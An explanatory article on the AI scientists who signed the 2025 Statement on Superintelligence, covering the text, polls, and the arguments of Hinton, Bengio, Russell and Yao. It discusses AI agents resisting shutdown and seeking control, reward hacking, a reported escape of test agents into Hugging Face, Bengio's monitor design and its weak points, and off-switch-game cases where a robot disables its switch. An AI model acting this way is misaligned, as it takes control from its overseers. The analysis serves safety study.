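# AI scientists who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

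## The statement and the AI scientists who signed it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit led by Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, published the thirty-word Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do intellectual work about as well as a person across most subjects. Nobody had built a superintelligence when the Statement came out, but several leading companies had announced that they meant to.

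Press coverage focused on the unexpected signatories, such as Prince Harry and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon. The AI scientists' signatures are more useful for judging whether the danger is real, above all those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

### What the text asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

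The ban covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system in the laboratory. It does not cover the AI systems that people already use, or more capable ones that fall short of superintelligence. The ban could be lifted only with both scientific agreement and public support. The statement does not require lifting it even then, so someone who thinks that nobody should ever build superintelligence can sign without contradicting themselves.

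To meet the scientific condition, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is a prediction about how real developers will behave. It would not be enough for them to agree that some careful team could do it in principle.

FLI did not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, how large a majority counts as "broad", or whether the views of researchers employed by AI companies would count. It also did not say which public has to buy in, such as Americans or people worldwide, or whether a poll would be enough or a legislature would have to vote. The statement names no government or agency to impose the ban and no penalty for breaking it. Developers cannot always tell before they train a system how capable it will be, so a working ban would need some measurable stand-in for "superintelligence", which FLI did not offer.

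Critics objected to this vagueness, but some signatories readily acknowledged it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the Statement "basically common sense" and agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted the remark in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. FLI says in the preamble that it aims to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

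FLI has also defined superintelligence in two different ways. The statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (FLI issued the release on 22 October 2025, but the web page is now dated 27 March 2026.) A system that beats every human at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis but cannot run a company or negotiate a treaty might well meet the second definition but not the first. The preamble's definition carries more weight because it appears directly above the sentence that people signed, and it makes the ban narrower.

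### Who signed

Hinton helped establish backpropagation, in which a neural network adjusts itself in response to its errors, as the standard way to train such networks. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He and Bengio are co-winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science (CBS News, *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*).

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He did early work on neural networks that model language and co-wrote a standard textbook on deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind current AI. Fortune (2024) described him as one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

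Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. Many people now building AI systems presumably learned the subject from it.

Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation, including cryptography and pseudorandom number generation. That work is not closely related to machine learning, and his signature matters partly because of his standing in China, where he mentored some of the country's most successful technology entrepreneurs, according to Fortune.

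Another signatory from Tsinghua, Ya-Qin Zhang, directs the university's Institute for AI Industry Research and is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, The Asia Business Daily reported in *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, who also signed, come from the much smaller group of people who work on AI risk full time. According to thezvi, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

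The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names two executives who have run AI companies. Emad Mostaque founded the image-generation company Stability AI, and Peng Zhang is chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Zhang's name is the more surprising because Z.ai builds large general-purpose models and competes with the firms the Statement is aimed at.

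Few employees of the leading Western laboratories signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI in its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), a tally by company from November 2025. None belonged to the leadership of these companies. Fifteen people is a tiny share of companies that employ thousands, although signing a call to ban an employer's stated goal takes some courage, and the number who agree privately may be larger. FLI found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, even though its newsletter had listed Meta researchers among the signatories a few weeks earlier. The tally covers only current staff, which might explain the difference, but FLI has given no explanation.

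Those who did not sign therefore include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. If the figure for Meta is right, they also include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was still Meta's chief AI scientist that autumn. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but had not expected them to sign, CBS News reported. He described them as "stuck in this race to the bottom".

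### The two texts of 2023

Three of those chief executives had signed a warning about AI before, which makes their absence from the 2025 statement more significant. Two earlier texts help explain why they didn't sign it.

FLI organised the first in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Russell. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign, and Yao was not among the prominent signatories. None of the major companies paused. Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

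The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published the second in May 2023. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed. Yao seems not to have signed at the time, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names three Turing Award winners as Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Ya-Qin Zhang, Ilya Sutskever (then OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shane Legg (a co-founder of Google DeepMind) as signatories.

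Of the three texts, the 2025 Statement appears to be the only one that all four scientists signed. The company heads who signed the May 2023 sentence did not sign the Statement, probably because the sentence committed nobody to anything, whereas the Statement would forbid what several of their companies say they are trying to build. A chief executive could still believe in the risk and decline to sign the Statement for that reason.

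The Statement also differs from the pause letter, whose pause would have applied immediately to the next large training run and then expired. The Statement's prohibition has no end date, but it applies to a kind of system that did not yet exist. thezvi, who signed the Statement and the extinction sentence but had declined to sign the pause letter, places the Statement between the other two, as more prescriptive than naming a priority but not a demand to stop building ordinary AI.

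### How many people signed

*Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, in Engadget, counted more than 800 signatories at the Statement's release. Before 9 a.m. New York time that day, Nolan (2025) reported more than 1,000 in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. The Future of Life Institute opened the Statement to the public and announced over 15,000 signatures the same evening. The Statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October 2025, and the institute's open-letters page showed 134,015 in the spring of 2026.

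Roughly half of the signatures arrived in the first ten days and the rest over the following months. The total includes about 5,000 people who signed the same petition through Ekō, a campaigning organisation. FLI checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names it publishes, but it confirms only some of those names by direct contact or by finding a public declaration. This is reasonable care for a petition. Most signatories are not AI researchers, so the total measures how widely the appeal has spread among the public and has little bearing on the first condition, scientific consensus.

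### The poll that FLI commissioned

To provide evidence on the second condition, FLI had the firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents were recruited from a panel and by text message. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points.

Few people have a ready opinion on superintelligence, so the pollsters first described it. They called it "superhuman AI", defined it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and gave examples. They also told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many AI researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents argued for "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks".

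FLI led with three results in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

- 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", which FLI equated with support for the status quo.

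The 64% combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, while 34% would accept it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (Transformer disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.) Only the 34% hold something close to the Statement's position, though their answer doesn't mention scientific consensus or public consent.

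Bryson Gillette classed 16% of respondents as "bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that includes both the 5% and people happy to leave development to normal business processes. It classed another 16% as ambiguous. Tegmark nonetheless announced in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This is defensible if a race means going as fast as possible. But his 95% includes everyone who was unsure and roughly one American in ten who would let companies develop superhuman AI like any other product, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for 95% support for a ban.

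A survey that a campaign pays for can still be sound, and this one had a decent sample and a description that included a line for each side. It shows which way Americans lean after a short briefing, but not how firmly, and 44% of the respondents had barely or never used AI. FLI could also get a helpful headline without falsifying anything, because the sponsor chooses which answers to add together.

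Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers, which counts against the view that the public is cautious out of ignorance. However, people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were more favorable to the industry, and 52% of those who work in AI supported unrestricted development when the pollsters asked about it as a separate option.

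The best evidence for the general picture is a poll that FLI had no part in. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 US adults that the firm ran and paid for itself that summer. About 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. The question differs from FLI's, and its opening words, "Some experts have proposed", probably led a few more people to say yes. Still, two pollsters with different sponsors and wordings both found that about two-thirds of Americans favour caution.

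### The demand returns in 2026

FLI and a coalition of unions, faith groups and advocacy organisations repeated the call on 4 March 2026 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles that also covers labels for bots and the criminal liability of AI executives. Hardin (2026) named Bengio and Russell among the endorsers in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, but not Hinton or Yao, though more than 100 further people endorsed the declaration. Endorsing it is a looser commitment than signing the Statement, because endorsers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. In a survey of 1,004 likely US voters that FLI published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI systems, a much milder proposition than a ban on superintelligence.

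The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* changes one word of the Statement's demand. Under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", the ban lasts until scientists broadly agree that development "can be done safely and controllably", while the Statement uses "will be done". Read literally, the Declaration's condition is easier to meet, since scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that every company would use it.

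## The reasoning of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton briefly explained his position in November 2025, a few weeks after the Statement came out. He argued that if people know that nobody can build superintelligence safely, they should stop trying, and that wide public knowledge of the danger might make stopping possible. His case for stopping rests on an argument about machine learning that he has made since 2023, but in that year he still considered a halt unrealistic.

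Bengio signed for a somewhat different reason. He thinks a safe way to build very capable AI probably exists and has founded an organisation to find it, but he fears that companies will build the dangerous kind first.

### Why Hinton expects machines to overtake people

Hinton long assumed that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In the spring of 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the risks. He said he had "suddenly switched" his views, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*.

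One of Hinton's reasons was how much GPT-4 knew. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he also estimated that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any single person, and he suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

The other reason was that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. Developers can run thousands of identical copies on different text, calculate how each copy's connection strengths should change, and apply the average change to all of them. Each copy then gains from the text given to all the others. People cannot do this, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's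 brain. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, each carrying perhaps a hundred bits of information, while copies of a large model can exchange billions of numbers at a time.

Digital systems need much more electricity to do this, but Hinton still concluded that they are "a new and better form of intelligence". His argument is strongest for breadth of knowledge. It is less clear that pooling what many copies have read also gives a system good judgement.

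### Why control is useful for almost any goal

The next step in Hinton's argument concerns agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, because intelligence alone does not make a system dangerous. An agent has to break its task into smaller goals, much as someone who wants to visit Europe must first get to an airport. Some of these smaller goals help with nearly every task. An agent cannot finish its work if it is switched off, and it can usually do more with more money, computing power or access. So it might resist being switched off and try to gain control, even though no developer gave it those goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

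Hinton doubts that people could shut down an AI system much more intelligent than they are, because it could talk them out of it. He has compared this to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy.

The argument is weak where it infers that a system will seek control because control would be useful. An agent with a narrow task might never consider seeking control, and training might teach it to accept correction. Yann LeCun rejects the inference. Hinton doesn't treat it as certain either. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%. That is a personal judgement, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a number. But someone can support the Statement without expecting disaster, if they think the risk is serious and developers have not yet shown how to avoid it.

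### Hinton's change of mind about stopping

Hinton told CNN in May 2023 that he had declined to sign the pause letter because people in China would not stop if people in America did, and because it would be hard to check whether anyone was complying.

The Statement avoids part of that objection because it would not prohibit the next ordinary models, which Hinton expects to bring large benefits in medicine. He also thinks rival governments will keep competing over weapons and cyberattacks but share an interest in preventing their own AIs from taking over, just as both sides in the Cold War shared an interest in preventing nuclear war.

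Hinton has little faith in the AI companies. In his Nobel Prize speech he criticised firms chasing "short-term profits", as BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted in *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. If the companies will not stop by themselves, governments have to press them, and governments respond to voters, which is presumably why he puts such weight on public knowledge. But this does not solve the problem of checking that he himself raised, because an alarmed public in one country cannot inspect a data centre in another.

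### AI that cares about people

Stopping development would only provide more time, which Hinton suggests using to build AI that cares about people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people should do this and give up trying to dominate systems more intelligent than themselves. The one case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. Evolution gave the mother instincts that make her respond to the baby's cries.

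The proposal has an advantage over confinement or an off switch, which a superintelligence would have reason to defeat. A system that truly cared about people would not want to stop caring, even if it could rewrite its own code, because it would foresee that people might then come to harm. Hinton compared such a system to a mother who would refuse to have her maternal instinct turned off because she does not want her baby to die.

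Hinton acknowledged that he did not know how to build an AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. Developers would have to make the system actually care and confirm that they had not merely taught it to sound concerned. The analogy also raises a problem of control, since mothers often overrule their babies for the babies' own good. A superintelligence that cared about people's welfare but not about their choices would keep them safe but leave them powerless.

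### What Bengio meant by "incapable of harming people"

Bengio wrote in a comment accompanying his signature that, to advance safely toward superintelligence, researchers must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use", according to BetaKit. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Malicious use means that someone asks a system to do something harmful and it complies. A perfectly obedient AI would solve the first problem but make the second worse, because it would help anyone, including terrorists.

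In his comment, Bengio treats superintelligence as something people might one day reach safely, so he sees the prohibition as conditional. He also wrote that the public needs "a much stronger say" in these decisions. Technical safety alone would not satisfy him, because whoever controlled a safe superintelligence could still use it to dominate everyone else.

Like Hinton, Bengio changed his mind late. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find the fixes in time. He stopped believing this when the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He now wonders whether the world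 would be better off if he had listened earlier.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and a dozen colleagues described his technical alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the ability to act on them. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a capable agent can score well by exploiting the difference. A very capable agent might seize the mechanism that issues the reward, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back.

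Hinton hopes to give a superintelligent system the right goal, while Bengio would rather build one without goals. His "Scientist AI" would be designed to understand the world and answer questions about it, but not to act.

It would have two parts. The first would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the second would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would treat what people write as evidence that they wrote it, without assuming that it is true, so it would not accept a false rumour as fact just because a million posts confidently repeated it. When the data were not enough to choose between theories, it would keep considering several.

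A Scientist AI could do research on its own, but it could also guard a more dangerous system. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm and block it if the estimate exceeded a limit. The calculation weights each theory's prediction by how probable the theory is:

P(harm | action) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(harm | theory, action)

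Suppose an agent doing maintenance at a power company asks to change the firewall settings, and the company blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. (The numbers here are invented.) The Scientist AI considers three theories about the change.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is routine | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
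| It will disable a safety system by accident | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| It will give the agent a way out of the network | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **1.44%** |

The total risk is over the limit, so the Scientist AI blocks the change, even though more than half of that risk comes from a theory that is very probably false. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the change.

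### Would it work?

The same example shows that the method could be fragile. If the Scientist AI gave the third theory a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, and moved the difference to the first, the total would fall to 0.99% and the change would go ahead. The decision therefore depends on the probability of a rare and unfamiliar danger, which is the hardest kind to estimate. A real system would also face too many possible theories to check, so it would have to approximate, and it might never generate the theory that matters.

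Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 100 independent actions, each with a 0.9% chance of causing serious harm, passes the test every time and still has about a 60% chance of causing harm at least once. A guard would need to track the total risk and set very low limits for the worst outcomes. It would also have to understand the world about as well as the agent it monitors, or the agent could find plans whose dangers the guard fails to detect.

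Someone also has to define harm. A system without goals can still become part of one that has them. For example, a user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim, carry out the answer, and ask again. Bengio and his colleagues know about this problem, and their design needs outside controls on how people use it. These doubts suggest that "fundamentally incapable" describes Bengio's aim better than it describes what a probability estimate could guarantee.

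Companies may have little reason to wait for such a system, since customers pay for agents that get work done. Bengio therefore founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop it. FLI was one of its first donors. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This is a lot for an academic project but very little compared with what the largest AI companies spend. Bengio wrote in October that he had "never been more confident" of finding a path to controllable AI, but that LawZero lacked time and people.

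### The Hugging Face break-in and Bengio's demands in autumn 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that about 1,200 agents reached the internet without authorisation and that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* treats the attack as a case of misalignment and connects it to a long record of AI systems cheating on their tasks.

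The incident supports part of Hinton's argument, because the agents, while working on tasks people had set, gained access nobody had given them. It is weaker evidence of a lasting drive for power.

*AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio's September 2026 article for TIME, calls it "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in its introduction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio told AFP the same month that AI was an international challenge like nuclear weapons, and that the world must govern it through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. Any such treaty would need the United States, whose president dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" that week, The Korea Times noted.

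Bengio came closest to repeating the Statement in his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said countries must agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also calls for licences, compulsory liability insurance and the reporting of all security incidents.

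This is also a conditional prohibition, although he did not use the word. It goes further than the Statement in one respect, because a system could cause large-scale harm long before it counts as superintelligence. But it is easier to satisfy, because a developer would need to convince independent experts about one system at a time, without needing broad scientific consensus or strong public support. Licensing would make his demand far more practical than the Statement's, since a regulator could apply it to a particular training run.

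Two weeks later, Bengio wrote a letter calling on researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He acknowledged that they have good reasons to stay, including better access to information, but argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough. He also rejected the claim that the United States must win the race against China, saying that neither country is ready to build such AI safely. He was still warning about the race in late November, when he spoke to CBS News for *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

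### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a paper by 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. The paper is about an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid progress caused by AI systems doing AI research themselves.

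The authors started from evidence that AI is already taking over AI research and development. At Anthropic, the share of this work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the policy institute GovAI. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, Stan reports. Once AI reaches expert level, a single company might be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if such systems cost about as much to run as today's.

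Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort. In the usual model, a value of 1.5 means that doubling total research effort makes AI software about 2.8 times as efficient. If AI does the research, more efficient software amounts to a larger workforce, so the next round goes faster. If the value is below 1, each round brings less than the one before and the acceleration fades. Historical data from three areas of AI research give values between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026). If AI research became fully automated, returns stayed in that range and no new bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months, so that a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

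The authors acknowledged that these conditions are far from certain, and they found no evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) explains that shortages of computing power, training runs that last for months, diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation could all prevent one. The historical estimates are also an unreliable guide because they come from a period when human researchers did the work and the supply of chips kept growing. They cannot show how much progress millions of AI researchers would make with roughly the same chips.

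Even a small chance of such rapid progress matters for the Statement, because scientists need years to reach a consensus and a company might go from expert-level AI to superintelligence in months. Defences can also lag behind threats. The paper pointed out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine.

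The 22 authors wanted governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and make those companies report how much of their research they have automated. They also proposed safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, ways to shut down dangerous experiments and international agreements to slow progress if necessary. GovAI also lists requests for emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and job losses. The authors did not ask for a prohibition. A speed limit could delay superintelligence considerably, but a company that met the safety requirements could still build it without any vote or scientific consensus. Pachocki and Clark could hardly have signed a call to ban what their employers are working towards, so the paper may show what the two sides can agree on more than what Hinton and Bengio would ideally want.

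### The October letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, again including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems that escape from test environments. The signatories came from over thirty countries (CNN Chile, *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*). They asked for an international body to set common standards for containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside its test environment. Companies would report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make the reports public (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*, 2026). The scientists also wanted developers to cut off internet access by default for models capable of hacking (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026).

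This is by far the narrowest request that Hinton and Bengio backed in 2026. A company could follow every recommendation and keep building more capable systems, including a superintelligence, as long as it contained them and reported its failures. The narrowness probably helped attract signatures from computer security experts who have no settled view on superintelligence. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told BetaKit that the scientists drafted the letter after talking with people in the AI and security communities.

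Better containment would help with the systems companies have now. It would do less to address Hinton's main worry, that a system far more intelligent than its guards could persuade one of them to let it out. Even for today's models, the Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security strong enough will probably take years, and warns that there may be many more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down.

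## The reasoning of Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao

Russell supports the Statement because he thinks AI developers, like engineers in other dangerous fields, should have to show in advance that their product is safe enough. Yao has said far less in public, but he too has pointed to a lack of proof. Both can hold this position without believing that a catastrophe is likely, as long as they believe nobody can yet show that it is unlikely.

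### Is the Statement a ban?

In the press release for the Statement, Hardin quotes Russell as saying that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yet the text he signed calls for "a prohibition", and another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the signatories had not meant to demand a ban, only that AGI should wait until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He and the interviewer spoke of AGI, although the Statement is about superintelligence. He has a point, because companies may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. He had defended the 2023 pause letter in much the same way, telling Sharma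 (2025) that it asked for time so that regulation could catch up, and that people who thought it banned AI research had misunderstood it.

But the comparison with medicines is imperfect. A company with a new drug can apply to a regulator and expect approval if the drug passes its trials, while the Statement includes no such process for AI developers. Most people would also call a rule that forbids all development until the conditions are met a ban. Russell's description fits the condition about scientific consensus much better than the one about public buy-in, which is not a safety measure, since people could refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence.

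Russell may resist the word because he expects someone to meet the conditions one day. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that his fellow signatory Nate Soares sees no way to make an AI system both superintelligent and safe. Russell thinks there is a way, but that it is long, narrow and difficult, and "not the path we're following".

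### How much risk Russell would accept

Russell told Whitworth that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Whitworth lists much higher estimates from the people who run AI companies: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell says Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, has given a range of 5% to 50%. Like Hinton's estimate, these are personal guesses, and some are about catastrophic harm in general rather than extinction.

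Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That range makes sense if the risk is about 0.1% a year, roughly a 10% risk spread evenly over a century. Compared directly with his limits, a 10% chance of extinction would be at least ten million times too high. The exact multiple hardly matters for his argument, because even if the 10% estimate were a thousand times too high, the yearly risk would still be about one in a million, or 100 times his more lenient limit.

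Demonstrating such a low risk is a harder problem. To show by testing alone that something fails less than once in 100 million trials, an engineer needs about 300 million trials without a failure (at the usual 95% confidence). Nobody can test human extinction even once, so a developer would need a convincing argument about how the system works, probably a mathematical one. Russell was even stricter in the Handelsblatt interview, saying the acceptable level was presumably "zero". No developer could meet that standard, so his figures from December are more useful.

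It is also hard to define "safe" for AI. Russell told Handelsblatt that an aeroplane should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but that general-purpose AI has countless uses and could do harm in as many ways. He therefore proposes "behavioral red lines", things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A regulator could check for these more easily than it could verify a probability of extinction. But a system that crossed none of them could still cause a disaster through behaviour not on the list.

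Russell wants governments to impose the requirement because he thinks companies cannot do it alone. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm", but that investors would replace anyone who tried. One company head told him privately that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell does not name this person, so nobody else can confirm the conversation. He also says that Amodei has publicly said he wants to stop, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

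### The off-switch game

Russell also has a theory of why current methods lead to unsafe machines. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This is fine in a laboratory, where a robot can do little more than drive to the lift. In the wider world it leads to Russell's "King Midas problem", as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) explains, named after the king who got exactly what he asked for and whose food and family turned to gold.

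A fixed objective also creates the problem that worries Hinton, a machine with a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell has put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He thinks a machine should instead try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is. (Bengio, by contrast, would prefer a system with no goals at all.)

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, showed why uncertainty helps. A robot considering an action has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off.

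Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which it is. (The numbers are invented.)

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = **2** |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = **6** |

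Letting the human decide is best, even though the robot thinks the action is probably good. The human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which saves 10 points in 40% of cases, or 4 points on average, compared with acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, the robot does strictly better by leaving the switch alone. It needs no special rule about obedience, because the human's decision gives it useful information. A random power cut would give it none, so the robot would have no similar reason to accept one.

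### When the robot stops deferring

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 points whether it acts at once or asks a human who never makes mistakes. If the human might even occasionally stop it by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of asking falls from 6 to 6 − 10e, so asking beats acting at once only if e is below 40%, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, the human would have to err less than 1% of the time. In this example, the robot has reason to defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone.

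It is sometimes reasonable for a machine not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might see adults much as adults see toddlers. Russell's best reply is probably that the machine is uncertain about what people want, and people may know that better than any machine. This reply helps only as long as the machine cannot learn what people want in some other way. In the basic game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

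Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because it would keep asking and get little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance between too much certainty and too little.

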